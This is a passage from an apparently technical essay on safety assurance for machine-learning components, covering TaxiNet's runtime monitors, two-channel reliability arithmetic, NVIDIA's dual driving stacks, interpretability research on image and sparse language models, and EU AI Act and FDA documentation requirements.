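Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. An error of 2 centimetres per second in sideways speed puts the GPS estimate off by 1.2 metres after a minute, and an error of 1 centimetre per second squared in acceleration puts the inertial estimate off by 2 metres after 20 seconds. The designers therefore use the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and start the inertial monitor from the better of the other two estimates. This limits the drift but makes the monitors less independent. If the vision monitor identified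 the edge of the taxiway as the centreline, a reset could copy that error into the GPS estimate.

The contingency manager turns the chosen estimate into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Its choice depends on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera's picture is representative of the training images, and helps determine when the aircraft can recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

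The team planned to generate the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the resulting code is correct. A separate tool checks contracts between components, much like the contracts McGeorge and Glomsrud wrote for their ferry.

| Part | In TaxiNet | What the safety argument needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Monitors, selector, contingency manager, steering and brakes | A full structural justification |
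| Interfaces | Picture in, offset and angle out | Quantities that other instruments can also measure |
| Network layout | 24 layers | Nothing |
| Weights | Set by training on taxiway pictures | Nothing, provided the monitors catch dangerous errors |
| Training data and process | Pictures with known offsets and angles | Enough to tell whether a new picture is representative |
| Specification of the task | Stay within 2 metres of the line | A complete list of hazards, of which this is only one |

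An aircraft with three other ways of finding the centreline may still need the network, partly because a monitor can be much less accurate than a component that steers. An estimate that may be wrong by a metre is too crude for smooth steering, but whenever it reads less than 1 metre, it is enough to confirm that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line. Cofer gave the network responsibility for performance and the monitors responsibility for safety. However, he also called the GPS estimate high-performance, which gives some force to the objection that this aircraft doesn't need the network.

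### Simulated mornings and afternoons

To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning pictures and then ran the simulation at four in the afternoon. They also trained it on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. In the runs that Cofer presented, the monitors kept the aircraft safe by slowing or halting it based on its predicted offset.

These runs show that the mechanism works against one kind of defect, which the engineers had chosen and knew how to provoke. Cofer's slides give no failure rate, no count of unnecessary stops and no comparison with an aircraft steered by the monitors alone, so they do not support a numerical safety claim.

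In the programme's second phase, the team worked on avoiding other aircraft. A conventional avoidance function backed up the network, and the engineers aimed to guarantee separation under stated assumptions about how the other traffic behaves. This line of work later moved from simulation to flight testing. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a paper by Cofer and colleagues on the flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

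### When two probabilities can be multiplied

A numerical claim would have to combine the network's reliability with that of its guard. Mobileye argued for separate sensor subsystems by multiplying their failure rates, which works only if the two channels (separate components, either of which can keep the system safe) fail independently.

Channels seldom fail independently, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 of all demands. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. The result is the same even if the channels are built by teams who never met.

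Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found an exception. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might claim it contains no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning it may well be incapable of failing.

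Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because perfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary between demands. A's failure on a demand suggests that the demand was hard, which would make an ordinary second channel more likely to fail too, but it does not change whether B contains a fault.

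The argument works only if p_B is small, which is easier to justify for a simple channel. Its specification can be short enough for people to check against the real hazard. Engineers can then prove that the code meets the specification on every demand, hard or easy. Testing can add support, but a single failure invalidates the claim, and the developer must then replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby thought a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would be credible for a suitable channel. Nobody could make such a claim for TaxiNet, so a network in this scheme has to be channel A.

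The formula assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about them, and one discovery can change both beliefs, for example a sign that the developers misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby handle this with a third number, C, for the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Making both channels much better would at most halve this, because C alone accounts for half of the total. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", which allows the simple channel a tiny probability of failure.

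TaxiNet steers continuously rather than on demand. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby replaced the failure probability of A with a failure rate, and C with the rate of failures caused by shared mechanisms such as sensors. They noted that aircraft guidelines already suggested building a system of the most critical grade, level A, from a level C main channel and a level A monitor. This arrangement could give developers a way around the level C limit in the planned aviation standard for machine learning.

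### When the monitor is an ordinary component

Assessors could claim perfection for only part of TaxiNet's guard. The selector and the contingency manager might qualify because their specifications are short and provable, but the position estimates would not. Littlewood and Rushby say that a monitor's internal model of the world fits some situations better than others, so assessors must treat its accuracy as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

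Suppose, then, that a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and an ordinary monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the failure, the joint rate is one in a million per hour. Now suppose that 5 percent of the network's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor. With f for the network's failure rate, s for the shared fraction and m for the monitor's miss rate in the remaining cases, the joint rate is

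f × [s + (1 − s) × m] = 0.001 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001] ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million per hour. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A monitor a thousand times better would lower the figure only to about 50, while cutting the shared fraction to 0.1 percent would lower it to 2.

In TaxiNet, a low sun that hides the painted line could cause both the network and the vision monitor to fail, since both depend on the line being visible. GPS doesn't need the line, which is a good reason to make it the first choice.

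The shared fraction is also hard to measure. If the engineers observe 60 network failures and the monitor catches every one, they can be about 95 percent confident that the fraction is below 5 percent. To be as confident that it is below 0.1 percent, they would need the monitor to catch every one of about 3,000 failures, which would take 3 million hours to observe at one failure per 1,000 hours. Simulation can produce failures faster, but only from causes that somebody has built into it.

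### Property, fallback and false alarms

Cofer himself raised the main doubt about the strategy, which is whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because the dangerous condition is a distance that several instruments measure. No such instrument measures whether a person is about to step off the kerb. A radar can confirm that something is there, as it does in SMIRK, but any component that identifies it will probably be another trained network.

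Some researchers accept this and build learned monitors. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, presents methods that detect unusual inputs using autoencoders and similar networks, and the test data include airport images. These monitors may well catch many failures, but they bring back the problem of hard demands, because a scene unlike anything in the training images is difficult for both the monitor and the network it checks.

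The strategy also requires a safe action to take when the monitor raises an alarm. A taxiing aircraft can stop. The Assured Autonomy team listed the decision to abandon a take-off as a further challenge. During take-off, stopping is safe only up to a certain speed, after which too little runway remains. Similarly, a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the collision that the monitor was supposed to prevent.

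False alarms would be a problem even with a good fallback. A monitor that checks the aircraft's position ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gave a false alarm, the aircraft would stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the network failed once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 36 needless stops for each necessary one. These stops matter because an aircraft standing on a runway is a danger to others.

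Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which designers got this balance wrong. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the two computers that managed the fuel, the one judged healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer ignored its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They propose monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning with little risk of a false one.

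The other incident was American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset an electronic data link, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, like the A320's software at Warsaw.

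### The dependability argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make a general case for leaving learned components unjustified. They argue that engineers need near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. A developer should therefore not rest a critical claim on a learned component, however well it performs in tests.

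A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, presented this as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They advise developers to treat the learned parts as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the system runs. They want regulators to require these external checks, along with diversity and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses. They consider research on better models necessary but not sufficient. As the learned share of a system grows, they observe, developers tend to rely more on making the model itself trustworthy, which Bloomfield and Rushby think typically gives little credible assurance.

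Perception is the weakest point in Bloomfield and Rushby's argument, as they acknowledge. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they explain that a system needs an accurate model of the world to act well. In a self-driving car, a learned perception system builds that model, and on the dependability view nobody can assure its accuracy. In the 2025 paper, they allow that a guard for perception may have to use AI itself, as long as it is diverse from the part it guards. But by their own standard, nobody understands that guard well enough either. A developer could argue that two different networks will seldom fail together, but she would need evidence about their shared failures, and she could not use the simpler formula for a possibly perfect channel.

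Another reply is that partial understanding of a network may be enough. In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) describes a method that replaces the network in a model of the system with a simplified stand-in. Engineers then use a model checker to work out how the stand-in must behave for the whole system to be safe, and they can use the result to monitor the real network's outputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* applies a compositional approach of this kind to TaxiNet. A developer can then state precisely what she needs from the network without explaining its weights.

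Such a monitor could catch a network that reported the aircraft 1.5 metres left of the line and a moment later 1.5 metres right of it, because no aircraft moves sideways that fast. It would have more trouble with a constant error. If every estimate were 1.5 metres too far left, the controller would steer the aircraft 1.5 metres too far right, and the sequence of estimates would look normal. Only an independent measurement such as GPS would reveal the mistake, which supports Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for external checks.

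The example of human pilots might also be raised as an objection, but it supports guarding networks more than trusting them. Airlines employ pilots without near-complete understanding of their brains, but regulators have a century of records of how pilots fail and have designed cockpits, checklists and two-pilot crews around those failures.

### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

NVIDIA uses a similar division in its 2026 design for cars. Its DRIVE AV system runs two complete sets of driving software, called stacks, in parallel. The newsletter Turing Post, citing NVIDIA's Ali Kani, describes one as an end-to-end system that learns driving behaviour from data. The other is a classical safety stack that provides redundancy, verification and explicit guardrails. An arbiter chooses between them. NVIDIA has announced that the software will be available in the Mercedes-Benz CLA in the United States by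 the end of 2026. It will provide level 2 driver assistance, so the driver will still have to supervise.

In Simplex terms, the arbiter is the decision module, but its job is much harder than the TaxiNet selector's. If the learned stack plans to pass a stationary van and the classical stack plans to stop behind it, the arbiter has no measured distance it can use to decide which plan is right. It could always choose the more cautious plan, but the car would make every needless stop the classical stack planned. It could instead let the learned stack drive whenever that stack's confidence is high, but it would be relying on the network's confidence being low when the network is wrong.

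NVIDIA's public summaries give an outsider little basis for judging this, because they omit the arbiter's switching rule, the share of dangerous plans it misses, and how often it switches unnecessarily. NVIDIA describes guardrails at the design, deployment and validation stages, and says that combining classical and end-to-end models ensures the safety of the whole system. It also runs an inspection laboratory accredited for AI functional safety, where partners can check that they have integrated its products safely.

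They also leave open how much the two stacks share. A "classical" stack may still contain learned components; Uber's modular system, for example, relied on a trained classifier. If both stacks used the same cameras or the same trained detectors, both could miss the same pedestrian, and the arbiter would detect no disagreement between their plans. An assessor would want to know how often both stacks fail in the same scenes. Until the company publishes that figure, the driver is the only guard in the CLA that is clearly independent of the software.

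## Image classifiers and sparse language models: structure inside the weights

External monitors are not enough for some learned components, such as a car's pedestrian detector. For these, it would help to be able to find modules in the network's weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, are trying to do this. If they succeed, weights might one day meet a requirement like the Common Criteria's for "well-structured" internals.

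### The car detector in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They looked for features, which are properties of the image that a unit or combination of units responds to, and circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights that connect them. Early layers detect edges and curves, and later ones detect things like wheels and floppy ears.

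One unit in a fairly late layer detects cars by responding when earlier features indicate wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. A set of notes on the essay, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, lists the car's body as a third ingredient. Simple arithmetic is enough to combine such features, and an engineer can say what the weights are for. Suppose the unit adds a wheel score to a window score, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. A car with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 gives 0.7. A bicycle with scores of 0.8 for wheels and 0 for windows gives −0.2, which becomes zero.

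In the slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares an unexplained network to a program whose variables have no known meaning. A reader has to work out that one variable means "wheel" and another "window" before the weights between them make sense.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers also tested their explanation of the network's curve detectors by setting weights by hand to make artificial ones. These responded to curves of many sizes and angles in roughly the same way as the network's own. This is close to the Common Criteria's test for a module description, that someone could build the module from it. But Olah and colleagues noted that the network's detectors also have many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

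One layer has a dedicated car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Another unit responds to the fronts of cars as well as to cat faces and cat legs.

### Superposition

A network can store more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units and letting the combinations overlap. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it frees units for other tasks and does little harm as long as the overlapping features seldom appear together.

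A layer of four units, A to D, could store four features with one unit each. With two units each, it could store six:

| Feature | Units it switches on |
|---|---|
| Dog | A and B |
| Car | C and D |
| Bus | A and C |
| Tree | B and D |
| Boat | A and D |
| Bird | B and C |

A unit that is on outputs 1. The next layer checks for each feature by adding the outputs of its two units, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. If the picture shows only a dog, the check for "dog" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the other five give zero, so all six results are right. If it shows a dog and a car, all four units are on and all six checks give 1, including those for a bus, a tree, a boat and a bird, which are not in the picture.

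The example exaggerates the problem, because the number of combinations that barely overlap grows exponentially with the number of units. But testing this network on one object at a time would never reveal the fault.

Under the Common Criteria annex, the cat-and-car unit has coincidental cohesion, the lowest grade. Overlapping features also resemble the tasks that shared memory in Toyota's throttle software. The comparison with cohesion fails because the unit may be the wrong thing to call a module. "Car" and "dog" can each be a coherent feature even if no single unit holds either, so the low grade may reflect the reviewer's choice of module more than the computation.

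The comparison with coupling fails for a different reason: the amount of coupling between features in superposition depends partly on the network's inputs. A reviewer can find a shared variable by reading the program, but these features interfere with each other only when they occur together. Two features that never occur together in the training images may often do so where the product is used.

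Superposition may also be less of an obstacle than many researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual units in certain layers of language models form as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to separate mixed features.

### Do trained networks divide into clusters?

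Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structure without asking what any unit means. They treated each weight as a link between two units, with the weight's size as the link's strength, and used an algorithm to divide the units into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. The score for a division into k groups is the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

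For each group Xᵢ, W is the total strength of the links that leave the group, and vol is the total strength of all link ends attached to its units. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside it, so a low score roughly corresponds to low coupling.

Any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The figures below are for a division into ten groups. The networks classify small pictures of digits or clothing, and the researchers had pruned them by removing 90 percent of the weights. Dropout is a common training method that switches off random units at each step.

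| Network | Link strength leaving a group | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no dropout | 71% | 74% |
| Digits, dropout | 67% | 74% |
| Clothing, no dropout | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing, dropout | 65% | 73% |

Of the 40 trained networks, 39 were more clustered than all 320 shuffled copies, so the clustering is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is slight. About two thirds of the link strength still crosses cluster boundaries, which is too much for a software reviewer to call low coupling. Six large image classifiers built by other researchers were also more clustered than nearly all their shuffled copies, but smaller convolutional networks often were not.

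Training can lower the score. When Filan and colleagues added a penalty for poor clustering to the loss function of some very small pruned networks, the share of link strength leaving a group fell from 59 to 46 percent. Test accuracy also fell, from 93.4 to 89.6 percent. The networks therefore made over 50 percent more errors, though Filan and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as small.

Even a well-separated cluster may not be a module in the engineer's sense. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which uses the same graph method, adopts a definition under which a module fulfils a specified function and could be replaced by another with the same function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that "modularity" in graph theory differs in important ways from the modularity engineers design. The n-cut depends only on the weights, so a cluster can score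 well without having a purpose anyone could state.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent the tangle from forming. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token (a short piece of text) in Python code. A transformer has layers that process each position in the text separately, and attention layers that copy information from earlier positions to later ones.

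After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each block to zero. They reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each unit then had so few connections that there was little benefit in spreading a concept over many units.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

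To find the circuit for a task, the researchers kept the weights fixed and trained an on-off switch for each small part of the network, turning off as much as possible while the model could still do the task. A part that was off gave its average output whatever the input, so it carried no information about the text. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 86 percent. When they instead switched off only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

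Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones, and an attention step copies the second unit's output to the end of the string. A developer could state the purpose and interface of every part, so this circuit comes closer to well-structured internals than anything else in the weights of the networks described so far. However, the circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. To argue for independence, a developer would have to show that the other 32 do not matter.

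The bracket circuit shows that a readable circuit can be used to predict a model's mistakes. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the same two in 40 tokens give 0.05. If the model's threshold were 0.1, it would treat the longer nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and then produced it in the complete model. The same kind of input also caused the mistake in dense models of similar ability.

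Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists size and computing requirements as obstacles.

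These limits matter less for some safety-critical networks than for a chatbot. Each ACAS Xu network has only 13,305 weights, so a hundredfold increase in computing might be practical. SMIRK's detector, with 7.5 million weights, is also below the size at which problems begin. But Gao and colleagues tested models of Python code, and sparsity may help less with a network that processes images.

### Explaining one weight at a time

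A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things on other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a single weight has one recognisable use across all of a model's training text.

They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules describing those places, each written as a small program. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". To test a rule, the researchers put the weight back only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

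recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss without the weight)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.00005, the recovery is 1 − 0.00005/0.0004 = 0.875. A second test restored the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, which should undo almost none of the rise. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and if the rule applied to no more than half the text. The last condition was needed because a rule that always applies would give full recovery without explaining anything.

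The strictest test used ten samples of text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rule.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it persisted with different passing scores and different language models writing the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the weights set to zero are trivial to interpret, so most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation. That is true but could mislead an assessor. If 99 percent of the weights are zero and 15 percent of the rest pass, more than 99 percent of all weights have an explanation, but 85 percent of the nonzero weights have none.

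The passing rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. But some of the failures may result from the rules themselves, which can refer to nearby words but cannot easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

| Part | InceptionV1 | The sparse code models |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | Ordinary code that a reviewer can read | Much the same |
| Interfaces | Photograph in, category out; mixed features between layers | Text in, next token out; some internal signals have plain meanings |
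| Network layout | Engineers chose it, but it does not fix what units detect | Engineers chose it, with more units for the same number of nonzero weights |
| Weights | Some readable circuits, with cars stored among dogs | Small circuits for 20 tasks; most nonzero weights without a verified rule |
| Training data and process | No pressure towards readable structure | A deliberate limit on connections |
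| Specification of the task | Labelled photographs | Python code; the researchers wrote the 20 tasks themselves |

A duty to justify structure could apply most directly to the fifth row. Engineers chose how many weights could remain, though not the weights themselves, and they can justify that limit much as a programmer justifies a limit on a function's complexity.

### How much of a large model can researchers explain?

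Researchers studying large models mostly work with networks that were not trained to be readable. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a language model with transcoders, extra networks trained to reproduce those parts' outputs using more readable features. Researchers can then graph which features led to a particular answer. Gao and colleagues credit the method with producing circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. They also say that it does not fully explain how attention layers choose what to copy, and that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. An assessor would therefore get an incomplete account of one answer, not a description of the model.

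Anthropic's next large result, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), concerns a smaller part of the model, the internal patterns that it can put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate these patterns in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and control.

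According to an online summary of the paper *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, these patterns are weaker than others in the company's model, Claude, but still affect its answers. Once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

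Most of what the model does, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts, does not depend on these patterns. The experiments measured what one part of the model is for, not how much of the model anyone can explain. A reviewer who could read all of these patterns would still know little about the rest of the model.

### What an assurance argument would need

A safety case has to support a claim about all of a system's safety-relevant behaviour, so an explanation that satisfies a scientist may be of little use in one. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. At that rate, explaining 10,000 behaviours would take one person more than 40 years. Automation could shorten this, but somebody would still have to list the behaviours, and nobody has such a list for open roads.

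The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it describes how the network gets its answers. A circuit can give the right outputs without being the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main results and found evidence that their circuits do not match the models' computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found a similar problem with the type of transcoder used in circuit tracing. In a small artificial model with known workings, the transcoders matched the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps.

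Salay and colleagues' objection that retraining could change the structure arbitrarily also applies here. There is little evidence on how much the structure changes. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different image networks, but they called their evidence anecdotal, and a curve detector is much simpler than a pedestrian detector. Filan and colleagues' scores varied little between training runs, though two networks can have the same score and entirely different groups. A developer could avoid the question by repeating the analysis after every retraining, as the ACAS Xu engineers would have to repeat their proofs.

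A reviewer also has to be able to repeat the analysis and reach the same conclusion. OpenAI released its sparse models and circuits, so an outsider, Drori, could reproduce the results and still dispute what they meant. But the conclusion can depend on choices of method that seem minor. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits in dense and sparse versions of a transformer that predicts steps in simple logical proofs. The two versions looked much alike when compared by their ten highest-scoring attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). However, many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them to include. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the similarity fell sharply. They also compared groups of connections and found low overlap, sometimes close to chance.

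An assessor could partly address this by settling the method before seeing the results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's pass rates, for example, differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules. The developer would have to name that model and the passing score in advance, since otherwise she could try several models and report the best result.

### Finding faults with an incomplete explanation

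No large network currently meets these conditions, but a partial explanation can still reveal a fault. One unsafe behaviour refutes a claim that a system is safe, and the engineer who finds it does not need to understand the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues derived a specific test from the bracket circuit. In SMIRK, engineers with a circuit for the check that rejected the construction worker might have known which other clothing to test. Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and think this could be a valuable tool for safety cases.

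The argument against relying on partial explanations is that people may treat them as complete. A diagram with 12 parts is persuasive, and a committee that has seen one may ask for fewer tests of the network's thousands of other parts. Researchers also tend to publish the circuits they understand, which are probably the simplest ones. An explanation that matches the network's behaviour but not its mechanism is especially dangerous, because it will agree with every test until the network receives an input on which its behaviour differs from what the explanation predicts.

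A regulator could allow for both by letting explanations add to the required tests but never reduce them. If a circuit suggests that a detector relies on the snow in the background, the developer would have to test it without snow. She would still have to run every required test even if the circuit suggested that the detector works as intended. This rule gives up some of the benefit, since a fully faithful explanation would make some tests unnecessary, but reviewers currently have no reliable way to recognise one.

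## Medical devices and the EU AI Act: what the law asks developers to explain

Regulators of medical software have to make decisions before researchers can explain a whole network. Suppose a company sells software that reads CT scans of the head and moves any scan that may show bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. Ordinary code loads the scans and sorts the list, and a network with 20 million weights scores each scan. The radiologist still reads every scan, but if the network misses a bleed, the patient may wait hours for treatment.

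To sell the scan reader in the European Union, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments have authorised to check products against EU law. In the United States it needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Annex IV, item by item

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Under Article 11, the provider, here the company, must write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, and its second point covers how the developer built the system. The right-hand column below contains invented answers for the scan reader.

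| Item in point 2 | Duty | What the developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Development steps, including any pre-trained parts | Describe | We started with a network trained on photographs and retrained it on 60,000 scans |
| General logic of the system | Describe | The network scores each scan from 0 to 1, and code moves up any scan above 0.6 |
| Key design choices, with rationale and assumptions | Give reasons | Reading neighbouring slices together missed fewer small bleeds than reading them singly |
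| Trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements | Describe, and in practice give reasons | We accepted more false alarms to catch more bleeds |
| System architecture | Describe | A diagram of the loader, network, list and alert |
| Training data | Describe | Which hospitals supplied the scans, and how radiologists labelled them |
| Planned changes | Describe | Yearly retraining with the same layout |
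| Validation and testing | Describe, with signed reports | Missed bleeds and false alarms, by age, sex and scanner |

None of these items sets a standard for how simple the architecture must be. The architecture item requires an explanation of how software components "build on or feed into each other", and a developer can satisfy that wording by drawing the network as a single box. At its higher levels, the Common Criteria also requires the developer to show that the internals meet a stated standard.

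The duty to give reasons covers only choices that somebody made. The developer chose the layout and the threshold of 0.6, and an assessor can ask to see the experiments behind them. Training set the individual weights, so the duty does not cover them. The annex also requires the developer to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" here probably means the main factors that a system takes into account, such as income and debt in a system that scores loan applicants. If it meant weights, no developer of a large network could comply.

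The standards the documentation has to support are mostly about performance. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and users must be able to interpret its output. A network with a very tangled internal structure could meet all of these requirements.

Under another annex to the Act, a notified body can still examine the training and test data, and demand more tests or run its own. It can also get access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only by a reasoned request after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. This restriction makes sense, given how little an assessor could learn by reading the parameters.

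### Dates, missing standards and exempt products

The company does not have to follow these rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in products covered by safety laws, including medical devices. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems on the Act's separate list of uses, such as recruitment.

If a company lawfully sells one copy of a product before the 2028 date, it can keep selling the same model without following the new rules until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining counts as such a change, because retraining can leave the architecture and code unchanged. An authority would probably ask whether the new weights affect the system's compliance, which it could judge only from tests.

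The lawmakers blamed the delay partly on late standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard officially listed by the EU is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. Without such standards, the company must describe its own solutions in detail, and the notified body must decide whether they are good enough. The amendments require the European Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together, "without undue delay", but set no delivery date.

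The duty to document could also become narrower before it applies. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where developers may skip parts of the Act because product law already gives equal protection. Article 11 is among the articles it may limit. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), a law firm's note written before the amendments became law, describes a separate proposal to make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

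Cars and aircraft are already outside most of the Act. Their safety laws are listed in a different section, so Article 11 and Annex IV do not apply to them directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules under those laws. The 2026 amendments added more places in aviation law where it must do so, and moved machinery into the same group. SMIRK's developers would therefore not have to prepare an Annex IV file if they put their pedestrian detector in a real car, although later vehicle rules might require something similar.

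### What the FDA wants to see

The US regulation for software that sorts scans for radiologists, 21 CFR 892.2080, requires a detailed description of the algorithms, including their inputs, outputs, limitations and "each major component or block". The company must also test the software on enough cases from the important groups of patients to show that it sorts scans effectively. European law similarly requires developers to describe the structure and meet a standard for performance.

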